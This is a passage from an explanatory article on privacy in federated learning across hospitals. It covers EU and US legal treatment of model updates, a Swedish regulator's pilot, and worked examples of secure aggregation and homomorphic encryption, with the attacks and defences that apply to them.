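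The legal status of an update can depend on who runs the server. Suppose the server recovers a record with 30 blood results and no name. A cloud company has nothing to compare it with, so the record may not be personal data in its hands. A rival hospital that treated the same patient last year could search its own files for a match, so for that hospital the record probably is personal data. The cloud company's position would change if it also stored that hospital's files and could search them.

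### A server that sees only masked sums

With secure aggregation, each hospital masks its update with random numbers that cancel out when the server adds up all the updates, so the server can recover only the sum. Under the SRB ruling, there is a good argument that the masked updates are not personal data for that server, because it has no realistic way to remove the masks.

The argument depends on the server's actual means, including what it can get from others. According to the judgment as quoted in Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation*, a court has to consider all objective factors, such as the cost of identification and the time it would take. If the operator's contract entitles it to the hospitals' keys or logs, or if it could easily persuade the other members to help, the masks may do little to support the argument. A network that wants to rely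 on the ruling should write the contract so that the operator can't obtain the keys, the logs or the other members' help.

Whether the sum of the hospitals' updates is personal data needs a separate assessment. The server divides the sum by the number of patients to get the next version of the shared model, which may have memorised some patients' records. The case for anonymity is weak if the server's operator is one of three hospitals in the round, because it can subtract its own update and be left with the sum of the other two. The case is much stronger with 20 hospitals and an outside operator.

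Masking also doesn't remove the sending hospital's duties. The hospital holds the records and can identify every patient, so by the reasoning in the SRB case it should tell patients that it will pass on information derived from their records, regardless of what the server can see. The ruling concerned written comments, not model weights, so applying it to federated learning is an argument by analogy. A cautious hospital would still sign a data protection agreement with the server's operator, because signing one is a small burden compared with the consequences of wrongly assuming it isn't needed.

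### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, data would not necessarily be personal just because somebody could use them to identify an individual, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. This could have helped server operators that receive model updates but can't identify patients.

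The data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026), the position keeps the existing definition but adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), published by the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, and the two sides can negotiate only after that.

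For now, hospitals have to work with the existing definition as the court interpreted it in the SRB case. The Brussels Times reports that other parts of the Council's position would allow some use of sensitive data to develop AI systems, with added safeguards, and exempt scientific research from certain obligations. Those changes could make it easier to justify training on patient records, but they wouldn't resolve whether an update is anonymous to the server.

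### The Swedish pilot

Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, two Swedish health care providers, took this question to a regulator before the EDPB issued its opinion. They wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days of their last stay. They had chosen federated learning largely to avoid sharing patient data with each other.

AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the project. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, advised the participants in workshops from September to December 2022 and published its conclusions in March 2023. IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) covers three questions that the participants and the authority chose together.

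| Question | IMY's answer |
| --- | --- |
| May each provider train the model on its own patients' data? | There appears to be a legal basis. |
| Do the providers disclose personal data to each other when they combine what they have trained? | Yes, in this project. |
| Is there a legal basis for that disclosure? | Possibly, if the data are not secret, but patient data generally are. |

The Swedish data protection authority (IMY) took the public-interest task as the legal basis for a health care provider to train a model on its own patient records. Swedish law lets providers use patient data to develop and assure the quality of their own work, and IMY had to decide whether this covers building a prediction model. The preparatory documents behind the quality rules date from the mid-1990s and describe tasks such as tracking infections and repeat operations, not developing AI.

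IMY reasoned that those documents described quality work as it was at the time and did not rule out newer methods. The National Board of Health and Welfare, which IMY consulted, also favoured a technology-neutral reading. This is a sensible way to read an old statute, but IMY concluded only that a legal basis "appears" to exist. That conclusion also depends on the project improving the provider's own care, so a model built mainly to sell to others would be harder to justify.

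In the planned system, each provider would train on variables such as sex, age and length of stay. IMY considered two ways one provider might use the combined model and its own data to learn about the other's patients: membership inference and model inversion, the latter being an attempt to reconstruct training records from a model's outputs.

The providers estimated that an attack would require specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. IMY concluded that an attack was cumbersome but possible, and that the providers would therefore be disclosing personal data to each other.

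The evidence for these attacks was thin. The project used no real patient data, so it couldn't show how many patients an attacker would find. The model inversion attack, as IMY describes it, adjusts an invented patient's values until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, then treats that patient as a probable member of the training data. But a good model should also give a very high risk to very ill heart failure patients it has never seen, so a high prediction alone is weak evidence that a patient's record was in the training data.

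IMY's conclusion is probably right anyway. In a network of two providers, each can usually work out the other's update from the combined weights, and attacks on updates can be much more effective than attacks on a finished model.

IMY also used a stricter standard than the EDPB adopted later. IMY found that disclosure could not be ruled out, whereas the EDPB requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant. A project with 20 hospitals and good test results might fail IMY's standard but pass the EDPB's. The pilot would have had difficulty meeting either, since a hospital could easily spare two weeks of a specialist's time.

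One possible legal basis for the disclosure was the Swedish rule on quality work, which covers a provider's own activities. The providers could argue that each needed the other's data to make its own model good enough, but IMY was unsure that the rule covered this. Another law requires public authorities, including both providers, to give each other information on request unless it is secret. Patient data are generally secret, and IMY did not assess whether any exception applied.

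The pilot therefore left the providers without a confirmed legal route to train the model together. It also did not settle who was responsible for the central server, whether each provider could lawfully receive data that came from the other, how to inform patients, or whether the training used more data than necessary. Of these questions, the one about the server matters most to a hospital that doesn't trust the operator.

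IMY stressed that its finding on disclosure did not apply to other forms of federated learning. It suggested reducing the risk with simpler models, less training, defences against the attacks and differential privacy, but tested none of them. AI Sweden later helped start LeakPro, which builds software to measure how much models and updates leak. Its partners include both health care providers. The pilot also prompted Valadi and colleagues' study of gradient inversion.

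IMY is a member of the EDPB, whose 2024 opinion likewise requires a case-by-case assessment. A Swedish hospital that wanted to proceed today would have better tools for measuring leakage and a clearer standard to meet. But if its updates were personal data, it would still have to comply with the secrecy rules.

### What the European Health Data Space will require

The European Health Data Space regulation, an EU law that entered into force in March 2025, will provide another legal route. It covers "secondary use" of health data, meaning use for purposes such as research, statistics and policy rather than the patient's own care. It permits secondary use for training and testing algorithms, including AI systems. The rules on secondary use apply to most kinds of data from March 2029 and to some others, including human genetic data, from March 2031.

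From then on, the process will work roughly like this:

1. A researcher or company applies to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state has to set up.
2. The access body checks the purpose and, if it approves, issues a permit. The regulation forbids some uses outright, such as setting insurance premiums or advertising to patients.
3. Hospitals that hold the data must make them available. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, although countries may make exceptions for certain important public purposes.
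4. The applicant works on the data in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system. The data are anonymised, or pseudonymised if anonymised data wouldn't serve the purpose.
5. The applicant may take only non-personal data out of that environment, and the access body has to review what the applicant wants to download.

A hospital will no longer be allowed to refuse access just because it would rather keep its data to itself. This removes one commercial motive for staying out of shared projects. A network whose hospitals already have a legal basis can probably continue without a permit.

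If researchers train a model across secure environments in several countries, an update has to leave each environment in every round. The rule on downloads doesn't let an update leave as a download if it is personal data. Officials also couldn't realistically inspect each update by hand, since a large network can produce thousands of them. One solution would be to run the coordinating server inside a secure environment too and export only the finished model, which would still have to be anonymous.

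### How US law treats the same update

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, protects "protected health information", which is broadly health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably do so. It applies to health care providers, insurers and their contractors. HIPAA has no equivalent of the EDPB's opinion on AI models, but it defines two ways for hospitals to take data outside its protection.

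- Under the "safe harbor" method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, full dates and most small geographical areas. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.
- Under "expert determination", a qualified expert concludes and documents that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is very small, taking into account other information reasonably available to that recipient.

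HIPAA's safe harbor is much easier to apply than the GDPR's test, and it can give a different answer. A creatinine of 2.1 is not among the 18 identifiers, and neither is an age of 71, because ages count only above 89. If the hospital strips the identifiers before training, a server that perfectly reconstructs the record obtains nothing that HIPAA protects. Under the GDPR, the same record could still be personal data if the server's operator could match it to a patient.

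The safe harbor works less well for text. Li and colleagues found that a language model trained on notes that still contain names and dates can reproduce them, so such a model isn't safe to treat as de-identified. Scans can also be a problem, because the list of identifiers includes full-face photographs and comparable images, and a detailed head scan may allow someone to reconstruct a face.

Expert determination is closer to the approach in the SRB case because it also considers what a particular recipient could do. An expert could take masked sums or added noise into account. However, the method depends on the quality of the expert, and HIPAA sets no numerical threshold for a "very small" risk.

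If the updates are protected health information, the server's operator may be a "business associate", a contractor that handles such information on a hospital's behalf. The hospital then needs a contract that limits what the operator may do, and the operator is directly liable for certain breaches of HIPAA. HIPAA expressly includes combining data from several providers to help them analyse their own operations among the services a business associate can perform. A coordinating server for a quality-improvement project fits that description well.

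An operator that receives the data for its own research does not become a business associate by doing so. The hospital instead needs the patients' authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or another permitted route, such as an agreement covering a "limited data set" from which it has removed the most direct identifiers. Two networks with identical software can therefore need different paperwork if one is used to improve care at its own hospitals and the other to produce findings for publication.

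Encryption doesn't necessarily change the operator's status. Under 2016 cloud computing guidance from the US health department, HHS, a company that stores encrypted patient information is a business associate even if it has no key. By the same logic, a server that receives only masked updates might be a business associate in the United States, while the SRB ruling suggests that it might not be handling personal data in Europe. The analogy isn't perfect, because a stored file can be decrypted in full, whereas secure aggregation is meant to prevent anyone from seeing the individual updates.

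A business associate also has to follow HIPAA's Security Rule, which sets standards for protecting electronic health information. Under the existing rule, an organisation can sometimes document why encryption isn't reasonable and use an alternative. In January 2025, after the attack on Change Healthcare, HHS proposed a major revision that would require encryption and multi-factor authentication with few exceptions. Hospitals would also have to get written confirmation at least once a year that their business associates had the required technical safeguards.

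The US government's regulatory agenda later listed May 2026 as the target for a final rule. Such dates often slip, and the proposal isn't binding until HHS finalizes it, so a hospital should check the rule's status before signing a contract with an operator. The hospital can also write the proposed safeguards into the contract, though they would protect updates from intruders but not from the operator.

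## Secure aggregation, which shows the server only a sum

The server needs only two totals to average the hospitals' updates: the sum of the updates, each multiplied by its hospital's number of patients, and the total number of patients. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server these totals without showing it any single hospital's update or patient count. It does not reduce the information about patients that each update contains.

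In the earlier example of federated averaging, hospitals A, B and C returned 0.40, 0.60 and 0.55 for one weight, with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients. With secure aggregation, A submits 400 and 1,000, B submits 1,800 and 3,000, and C submits 3,300 and 6,000, all disguised. The server learns the totals, 5,500 and 10,000, and divides them to get the same 0.55. It doesn't learn how many patients each hospital has.

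The standard protocol comes from Google. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed it for mobile phones and described it in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017).

### Masks that cancel

Take three hospitals that hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, the mask. The first hospital of the pair adds it and the second subtracts it. If the masks are +4 between A and B, −2 between A and C, and +6 between B and C, then

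- A sends 5 + 4 − 2 = 7
- B sends 7 − 4 + 6 = 9
- C sends 9 + 2 − 6 = 5

The server adds 7, 9 and 5 and gets 21, the same total as the unmasked values, 5 + 7 + 9. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The server can't work out what A holds from the 7 that A sends, because different masks could have turned any other number into 7.

This works only if every possible mask is equally likely. If masks always lay between −10 and 10, a hospital that sent 1,000 would reveal that its number was large. The protocol therefore converts weights to whole numbers and adds them as if on a clock, which returns to zero after a fixed maximum. On a clock with 100 positions, 97 + 8 gives 5, and a random mask makes every position equally likely. The clock must be big enough to hold the true total.

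Hospitals that communicate only through the server also need to agree on masks without the server learning them. They use Diffie-Hellman key agreement, which works roughly like this with small numbers. Everyone knows the numbers 3 and 17. A picks a secret key, 7, and publishes the remainder when 3⁷ is divided by 17, which is 11. B picks 6 and publishes the remainder of 3⁶, which is 15. A then raises 15 to the power 7, B raises 11 to the power 6, and both get a remainder of 8 when they divide by 17. The server has seen 11 and 15 but neither secret key. It could find these keys by trying every possibility, so real keys have nearly 80 digits.

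Each weight in a neural network needs its own mask. Both hospitals in a pair feed their shared secret into the same random number generator, so they get the same list of masks. For the small digit-reading network, one shared secret produces all 199,210 masks.

### When a hospital drops out

If C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed on masks, the server receives only 7 and 9. These add up to 16 instead of 12, because nothing cancels A's −2 and B's +6. The server needs C's secret key to work out those two masks.

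Each hospital prepares for this by splitting its secret key into shares, one per hospital, before it sends its update. Suppose C's key is 12 and any two shares should be enough to rebuild it. C picks a straight line with height 12 at zero, such as 12 + 5x. It gives A the height at 1 (17), gives B the height at 2 (22), and keeps the height at 3. Two points determine a line, so the server can recover 12 from 17 and 22. A single point fits lines with any height at zero, so one share reveals nothing about the key. To require more shares, C uses a curve instead of a line.

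But C may only have been slow. If its masked value, 5, arrives after the server has rebuilt C's key, the server can remove the masks and read the true value, 9. A malicious server could do this on purpose by pretending that C had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues solve this by having each hospital add a second, private mask, which it also splits into shares. If C's private mask is 8, C sends 13 instead of 5. The server can request shares of a hospital's key from the others if that hospital dropped out, or shares of its private mask if its update arrived. Honest hospitals never provide both for the same hospital. If C's 13 arrives late, the server can remove the masks C shares with A and B, but the resulting 17 still includes C's private mask of 8, which is hidden from the server.

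The whole protocol takes five steps in each round:

1. Each hospital creates two pairs of keys, one for making masks and one for encrypting shares, and sends the public halves to the other hospitals through the server.
2. Each hospital splits its secret mask-making key and its private mask into shares, and sends these to the others in encrypted form.
3. Each hospital sends its masked update.
4. The server announces whose updates arrived. In the version that guards against a malicious server, the hospitals sign this list and check each other's signatures, so the server can't give them different lists.
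5. The remaining hospitals send the shares the server needs, and the server removes the leftover masks to get the sum.

### What the protocol guarantees

Bonawitz and colleagues prove that the server learns nothing about the updates beyond their sum, as long as standard cryptography holds and not too many hospitals help the server. How many is too many depends on the threshold, the number of shares needed to rebuild a secret. In a network of 12 hospitals:

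- If no hospital helps the server, a threshold of 7 is enough. Every sum then covers at least 7 hospitals, and up to 5 can drop out.
- If up to 3 hospitals might help the server, the threshold has to be 9. Every sum then covers at least 6 other hospitals, and up to 3 can drop out.

Hospitals that collude with the server are dangerous because they know the masks they have in common with other hospitals and hold shares of everyone's secrets. If 11 of the 12 collude, no protocol can protect the last one, because the 11 can subtract their own updates from the sum to get the remaining update.

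Secure aggregation keeps each hospital's update private but does not guarantee that the total is correct. A malicious server can still announce a false total, and a malicious hospital can send a false update, which the server cannot inspect because it is masked.

Secure aggregation also leaves intruders much less to steal. In an earlier version of the work, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out that someone who breaks into the server after the hospitals have exchanged keys gains nothing, even if the server logged every message. The archive of 2,450 updates from 49 hospitals would shrink to 50 readable sums, one per round.

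### Why a dozen hospitals need less machinery than a million phones

Every pair of participants needs a shared secret. Twelve hospitals make 66 pairs, a thousand phones make 499,500, and a million phones make about 500 billion. For n participants and a model with m weights, the costs of the 2017 protocol grow in proportion to the following:

| | Computation | Traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each participant | n² + mn | n + m |
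| Server | mn² | n² + mn |

The server has to do much more computation when participants drop out, because it must recreate every mask that a missing participant shared with the others. In tests with 1,000 participants and 100,000 weights, the server needed about 5 seconds when everyone stayed, 3 minutes when 10% dropped out, and 7 minutes when 30% did.

The extra traffic is modest. With 1,024 participants and about a million 16-bit weights, each participant transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would by sending the plain update. The same formula gives about 1.25 times for 12 hospitals, and nearly all of the increase comes from the few extra bits each number needs so that the total fits.

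Much of the later research tries to make the protocol work for more phones. In *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues have each participant share masks with only a few others. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) report in *DisAgg* that this version, known as SecAgg+, cuts the growth of the server's workload from n² to n log n, where n is the number of participants. Their own protocol has a small committee of phones do most of the adding. They calculate that with 100,000 phones it would be 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier protocol.

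A protocol for phones has to set up keys between strangers repeatedly and keep working when many of them drop out. A stable group of hospitals needs little of this and can exchange keys once, before training starts. Li, Lin and colleagues use this kind of stability in their LERNA protocols, where the same participants reuse one set of secret shares and save an exchange of messages in every round.

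### Protocols tested on medical data

Taiello, Cansiz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning* that protocols designed for phones suit hospitals poorly. They added two simpler protocols to Fed-BioMed, an open-source framework for federated learning in health care. In both, hospitals set up their keys once and then send one protected message per round.

The first, Low Overhead Masking, uses cancelling masks like those above. Each pair of hospitals agrees on one lasting secret and combines it with the round number to make new masks for each round. The second, Joye-Libert, is a form of encrypted addition. The hospitals jointly calculate the sum of their secret keys without revealing any single key, and give that sum to the server. The server can use it to decrypt the total of the updates, but no individual update.

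Taiello and colleagues tested masking and Joye-Libert on four medical datasets: heart disease records from four hospitals, brain scans from three, prostate scans divided among four participants, and blood glucose readings divided among 180, of whom 18 took part in each round. Masking was faster in every test because adding numbers is quicker than raising them to large powers. When participants trained on ordinary processors, masking took less than 1% of the total time.

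For the prostate model, which has 7.4 million weights and ran on a graphics processor, protecting the updates took about 40% of the total time, so each round took roughly two-thirds longer than training alone. The protection step took less than 10 seconds, and its share was high mainly because the graphics processor made training so fast.

Accuracy changed by no more than 2%. Since the masks cancel exactly, any real loss must come from turning the weights into whole numbers. In the glucose test, the software limited weights to the range −3 to 3 and rounded each to one of 8,192 levels, about 0.0007 apart.

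In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Medical Imaging*, Haj Fares and Saad (2024) found similarly small losses when they used SecAgg+ on images of blood cells. Accuracy fell from 98.76% to 98.11% with 10 simulated hospitals and from 97.77% to 97.01% with 20. Some of the drop may be chance variation between training runs.

The most recent measurements show how quickly the costs of the original protocol grow. Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, trained a small model on recordings of brain activity, divided among up to 70 simulated sites. The total aggregation time over 100 rounds, in seconds, was as follows:

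| Protocol | 10 sites | 40 sites | 70 sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, masks between all pairs | 11 | 179 | 814 |
| Masks between a few neighbours | 9 | 25 | 49 |
| The same, with checks against a malicious server | 26 | 48 | 76 |

At 10 sites, the choice of protocol makes little difference, and the checks against a malicious server add less than a fifth of a second per round. But Rajabi and Toorani's whole run took about 56% longer with secure aggregation than without it. The cryptography accounts for only seconds of the extra time, so the additional message exchanges and the simulation software are more likely causes. They ran everything on one computer and staged no dropouts or attacks, so their figures don't include the overhead of recovering from a dropout. They also didn't keep the accuracy results from the runs without protection, so they can't show the effect on accuracy.

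### When the sum gives a hospital away

With only two hospitals, secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from an outside server but not from the other hospital, which can work it out from the average and its own update. If hospital A's update is 5 and the average for two equally large hospitals is 6, then hospital B's update is 2 × 6 − 5 = 7. Secure aggregation would therefore not have changed the Swedish regulator's finding that the two providers in its pilot would disclose personal data to each other.

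The sum protects patients better when more hospitals contribute, because it mixes their updates. If three hospitals each take one training step on a batch of 64 patients, the sum reveals about as much as one update from a batch of 192. This helps because the attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovers a much smaller share of a large batch than of a small one, though unusual patients remain the most exposed. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) warns that a malicious server could recover all the data from such sums over enough rounds. The server would not necessarily learn which participant each record came from, but a clinical note containing a patient's name would still identify that patient.

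Parts of a sum can also come from a single hospital. Models that read text or diagnosis codes often have weights that change only when a particular word or code occurs in the training data. If only one hospital has a patient with a rare code, every other hospital sends zero updates for those weights, and the sum is that hospital's own update. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes revealing each number in the sum only if enough participants contributed a nonzero value. With 256 participants, this raised their traffic by about a fifth when 10% of the numbers needed extra masking, and by much more when 40% did.

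Secure aggregation can also expose a hospital's update when the set of participating hospitals changes. If the updates from hospitals A, B and C add up to 21 and those from A and B add up to 12, the server can subtract to find that C's update is 9. Updates normally change from round to round, so the subtraction gives only an approximate answer. But it can be exact if C seems to drop out and A and B resend the same updates without it, because the server has both totals once C's late message arrives. New masks for the second attempt don't prevent this, but the recovery procedure in the 2017 protocol does, because it lets the server unmask only one total. Simpler protocols without that procedure should have the hospitals wait for C or start a new round with fresh training.

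The server can also work out individual values by combining several partial sums. If A and B add up to 12, A and C to 14, and B and C to 16, then A holds (12 + 14 − 16) / 2 = 5, B holds 7 and C holds 9. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an earlier attack of this kind, in which the server sends out the same model every round and tracks who takes part. The attack works only if participants train on the same data each time, as hospitals usually do. Phones that join only once are safe from it. A hospital can defend itself by refusing to train twice on the same model, and a network can keep its membership fixed.

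Secure aggregation does not limit what the finished model reveals, as *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) notes about its own use of the method. Hospitals can also limit what anyone can learn from the sum by adding noise to their updates before masking them.

### When the server cheats

A malicious server can invent participants. It knows their masks and updates and holds their shares of everyone else's secrets. If A is the only real hospital in a round, the server can subtract the invented updates from the sum to get A's update, however high the threshold is.

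A list of public keys that the server doesn't control protects against fake participants, because each hospital can use it to check that the others' messages come from real members. Phones have no easy way to set up such a list, but a dozen hospitals can exchange keys when they sign their contract. A hospital should also refuse to take part in a round with too few known members.

A server can also send different models to different hospitals. Pasquini and colleagues showed that it can choose these models so that the sum reveals one hospital's update, no matter how many others take part. This works even when the masks function as designed, because each update depends on the model the hospital received, which gives the server some control over the numbers that go into the sum.

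Hospitals can prevent this by making sure that they all received the same model, as the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends. Pasquini and colleagues describe two ways to do it:

- Each hospital signs a short digital fingerprint of its model and sends it to the others, and they stop if any two differ. This can add an exchange of messages to the round.
- The hospitals use the model itself as an ingredient when they calculate their masks. If two hospitals received different models, their masks don't cancel and the server gets a meaningless total. This needs no extra exchange.

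Both depend on the list of public keys, and neither stops the server from sending the same altered model to everyone. Hospitals therefore still have to check the model for signs of tampering before training it.

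## Encrypted computation and protected hardware

Secure aggregation still shows the server the sum of the updates, and therefore every new version of the shared model. Homomorphic encryption can hide both. It lets the server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them, and the total is encrypted too. Only someone with the secret key can decrypt the updates or the total, so the hospital has to trust whoever holds the key, rather than the server, to keep its updates private.

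### Adding numbers the server can't read

Take the three hospitals that hold 5, 7 and 9, a clock with 10,000 positions, and the secret key 37. To encrypt its 5, hospital A picks a random number, 412, and multiplies it by the key, which gives 15,244, or 5,244 on the clock. It then adds 100 × 5 and a small random error of 2 to get 5,746. The encrypted message, or ciphertext, is the pair (412, 5,746). The other hospitals do the same:

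| Hospital | Value | Random number | Error | Ciphertext |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 412 | +2 | (412, 5,746) |
| B | 7 | 903 | −1 | (903, 4,110) |
| C | 9 | 158 | +3 | (158, 6,749) |

The server adds the pairs and gets (1,473, 6,605). The key holder multiplies 1,473 by 37, which is 4,501 on the clock, and subtracts that from 6,605 to get 2,104. The key holder then divides by 100 and rounds to get 21, the sum of the three values.

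Without the errors, anyone who knew one hospital's value could solve for the key. The errors also add up, here to 4, but the answer stays correct as long as their total is below 50. A real key is a list of thousands of numbers, so nobody can guess it. Real schemes also have a public key that a hospital can use to encrypt but not decrypt.

### Why ciphertexts are so large

In this example, hiding a single digit takes two numbers of up to four digits each. Real ciphertexts are larger than the data they hide for the same reasons. The random part has to be as long as the key, and every number in the ciphertext needs spare room for the errors.

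CKKS, a popular scheme for approximate arithmetic, reduces the waste by packing many values into one ciphertext. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption for Cardiovascular Disease* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, 2026) uses CKKS with ciphertexts made of two lists of 8,192 numbers each. At 100 bits per number, a ciphertext takes up about 200 kilobytes, whether it holds one weight or the maximum of 4,096. The digit-reading network with 199,210 weights would need 49 ciphertexts, or about 10 megabytes instead of 0.8 unencrypted. Masking adds only about a quarter to the traffic of 12 hospitals.

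Bad packing makes encrypted updates much larger than necessary. Sharma and colleagues report encrypted updates of about 5.4 megabytes for a network with only 66 weights, which would all have fitted into one ciphertext. They also report 1.8 kilobytes for a model with 11 weights, but this is probably a mistake, since even one ciphertext at their settings would be far larger.

### Who holds the key

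The simplest arrangement is to give every hospital a copy of the same key and keep it from the server. Sharma and colleagues did this with four sites. But the server's operator needs only one copy to read every hospital's updates. In a network of 12 hospitals, any one of them could hand over the key, or a thief could steal it from the one with the worst security. A hospital that obtained another's encrypted updates could also read them.

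Two of the four sites in that study ran on the same platform as the server, in separate software containers, so the platform's administrators could probably have accessed the key. This hardly matters in a technical test, but the encryption would give very little protection to a hospital that pays the server's operator to run the hospital's side of the system too.

A network can instead give the key to a separate authority, such as a public agency, which decrypts only the totals. No hospital can then read another's ciphertext, and the server can't read anything without the authority's help. The hospitals have to trust the authority and the server's operator not to collude, which is easier if the two have different owners and answer to different regulators. The server could also trick the authority by submitting A's encrypted (412, 5,746) as if it were the sum, because an encrypted total looks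 just like a single hospital's ciphertext.

The best option for hospitals that trust nobody is to split the key. Suppose A holds 20, B holds 9 and C holds 8. These shares add up to the key, 37, but nobody ever adds them. To decrypt the total, each hospital multiplies 1,473 by its own share and adds a small error so that nobody can work out the share. Their results on the clock are 9,461, 3,255 and 1,786, which add up to 4,502. Subtracting that from 6,605 gives 2,103, which again rounds to 21.

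Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues (2021), in *Truly privacy-preserving federated analytics for precision medicine with multiparty homomorphic encryption*, describe a system in which nobody can decrypt a hospital's update without that hospital's help, even if all the others collude. But if the hospital helps decrypt a total, the colluding hospitals can still work out its update by subtracting their own.

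If decryption requires every hospital's share of the key, one hospital with a broken connection can stop the whole network. A threshold scheme avoids this by letting, say, any 8 of 12 hospitals decrypt, but then 8 colluding hospitals can read the updates of the other 4.

Splitting the key doesn't stop the server from submitting one hospital's ciphertext for decryption as if it were the total, and Froelicher and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol. A hospital could protect itself by collecting all the ciphertexts and adding them up before it helps to decrypt. With 12 hospitals and the digit-reading network, it would download about 120 megabytes per round.

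Who holds the key may also matter legally. Froelicher and colleagues cite privacy lawyers who consider data processed this way anonymous under the GDPR. As with masked updates, whether the data counts as anonymous depends on what the server's operator could realistically obtain, and a split key is much harder to obtain than a shared one.

Encryption doesn't guarantee a correct total either, because the server can change a number without being able to read it. If the server adds 100 to the second half of the encrypted total, the hospitals decrypt 22 instead of 21.

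### Encrypting the sum or the training itself

Most federated projects that use homomorphic encryption use it only for aggregation. Each hospital decrypts the shared model, trains it on unencrypted records on its own computers, and encrypts the update. The server only has to add the encrypted updates, which takes little computation.

Training on encrypted records is far harder because it needs long chains of multiplications. In the example, A's 5 and B's 7 are stored with errors as 502 and 699. Adding them leaves an error of 1, but multiplying them gives 350,898 instead of 350,000, an error of 898, and the clock has to be much bigger to hold the result. After enough multiplications, the errors become too large to recover the answer, unless the computer refreshes the ciphertext through bootstrapping. Froelicher and colleagues say that bootstrapping on a single server takes 100 to 10,000 times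 as much computation as any other operation. Division isn't available, so programmers approximate it with additions and multiplications.

A hospital with its own computers gains little from encrypting the training, because its records are already on site. Encrypted training makes more sense for a hospital that rents machines. *Are you managing the privacy risk of your AI?*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, calls fully homomorphic encryption impractical for training but practical for federated aggregation, which seems right.

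Froelicher and colleagues took a middle course. Each hospital calculates with its own unencrypted records and the encrypted result of the previous step, so not even the hospitals see the intermediate results. When a ciphertext needs refreshing, the hospitals refresh it together by exchanging messages, which takes much less computation than bootstrapping. At the end, they jointly convert the result into a form that only the researcher who asked for it can decrypt.

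### Survival curves and a genetic study

Froelicher and colleagues tested their system by repeating two published medical analyses of pooled data. They split the data across several machines to imitate separate hospitals.

One analysis produced survival curves, which show the share of patients still alive over time, for 1,662 people with advanced cancer who had received immunotherapy. If 200 patients are alive just before some date and 10 die on it, the curve falls by 5%, so the hospitals only need to add up two counts for each date. With the data split three ways, the curves computed under encryption were identical to the originals. The calculation took less than 12 seconds even with 96 sites, and having ten times as many patients barely changed the time.

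The genetic analysis was a harder test. It fitted a regression for each of about 4 million genetic variants to look for links with the amount of virus in the blood of 1,857 people with HIV. With 12 sites, the faster of two versions finished in under an hour. It found the same two regions of the genome, on chromosomes 3 and 6, as the pooled analysis.

The faster version's P values were off by only 0.009 powers of ten on average across all variants, but by 0.85 at the strongest signals, which matter most. The signal on chromosome 3 cleared the significance threshold by only about 0.84, roughly the size of that error. The slower, exact version cut the error at the strongest signals to 0.14, so it is safer for borderline findings. Both versions were far more accurate than the usual alternative, in which each site analyses its own patients and a researcher combines the results. The combined results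 were off by 8 powers of ten at the strongest signals and included many associations that were probably false, because each site had only about 155 patients.

This was an impressive demonstration, though not the first encrypted genetic study. Froelicher and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2021) added a missing reference to earlier work by Blatt, Goldwasser and others. The demonstration didn't involve neural networks, and the machines had fast connections. Halving the bandwidth and doubling the delay increased the running time by up to 26%.

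### Newer tests

In *A multiparty homomorphic encryption approach to confidential federated Kaplan–Meier survival analysis*, Veeraragavan, Boudko and Nygård (2026) scaled up the survival analysis to 60,000 synthetic breast cancer patients at up to 500 sites. The decryption key is split among a committee, and a set number of members must cooperate to use it. The survival curves matched those computed from pooled data to within around one part in a hundred million.

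They also showed that if the committee releases the total counts for each date to every site, each site can subtract its own, just as with updates. Their system therefore publishes only the curve. A fall of 5% could mean 10 deaths among 200 patients or 50 among 1,000, so the curve alone doesn't reveal the counts.

Two gaps remain. If the coordinating server also combines the committee's partial decryptions, it can briefly see the totals. And before encryption starts, the sites share their patients' survival times unencrypted to agree on a common list of dates. A small hospital could reveal a lot this way. The sites could avoid this by agreeing in advance to count by calendar month.

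Sharma and colleagues trained models to predict heart attacks and heart failure within four years, using Swedish registry data on 660,427 people. Encrypting the aggregation didn't hurt accuracy. Their small neural network reached an AUC of 0.686 with encryption and 0.680 without it, a difference well within the variation between sites.

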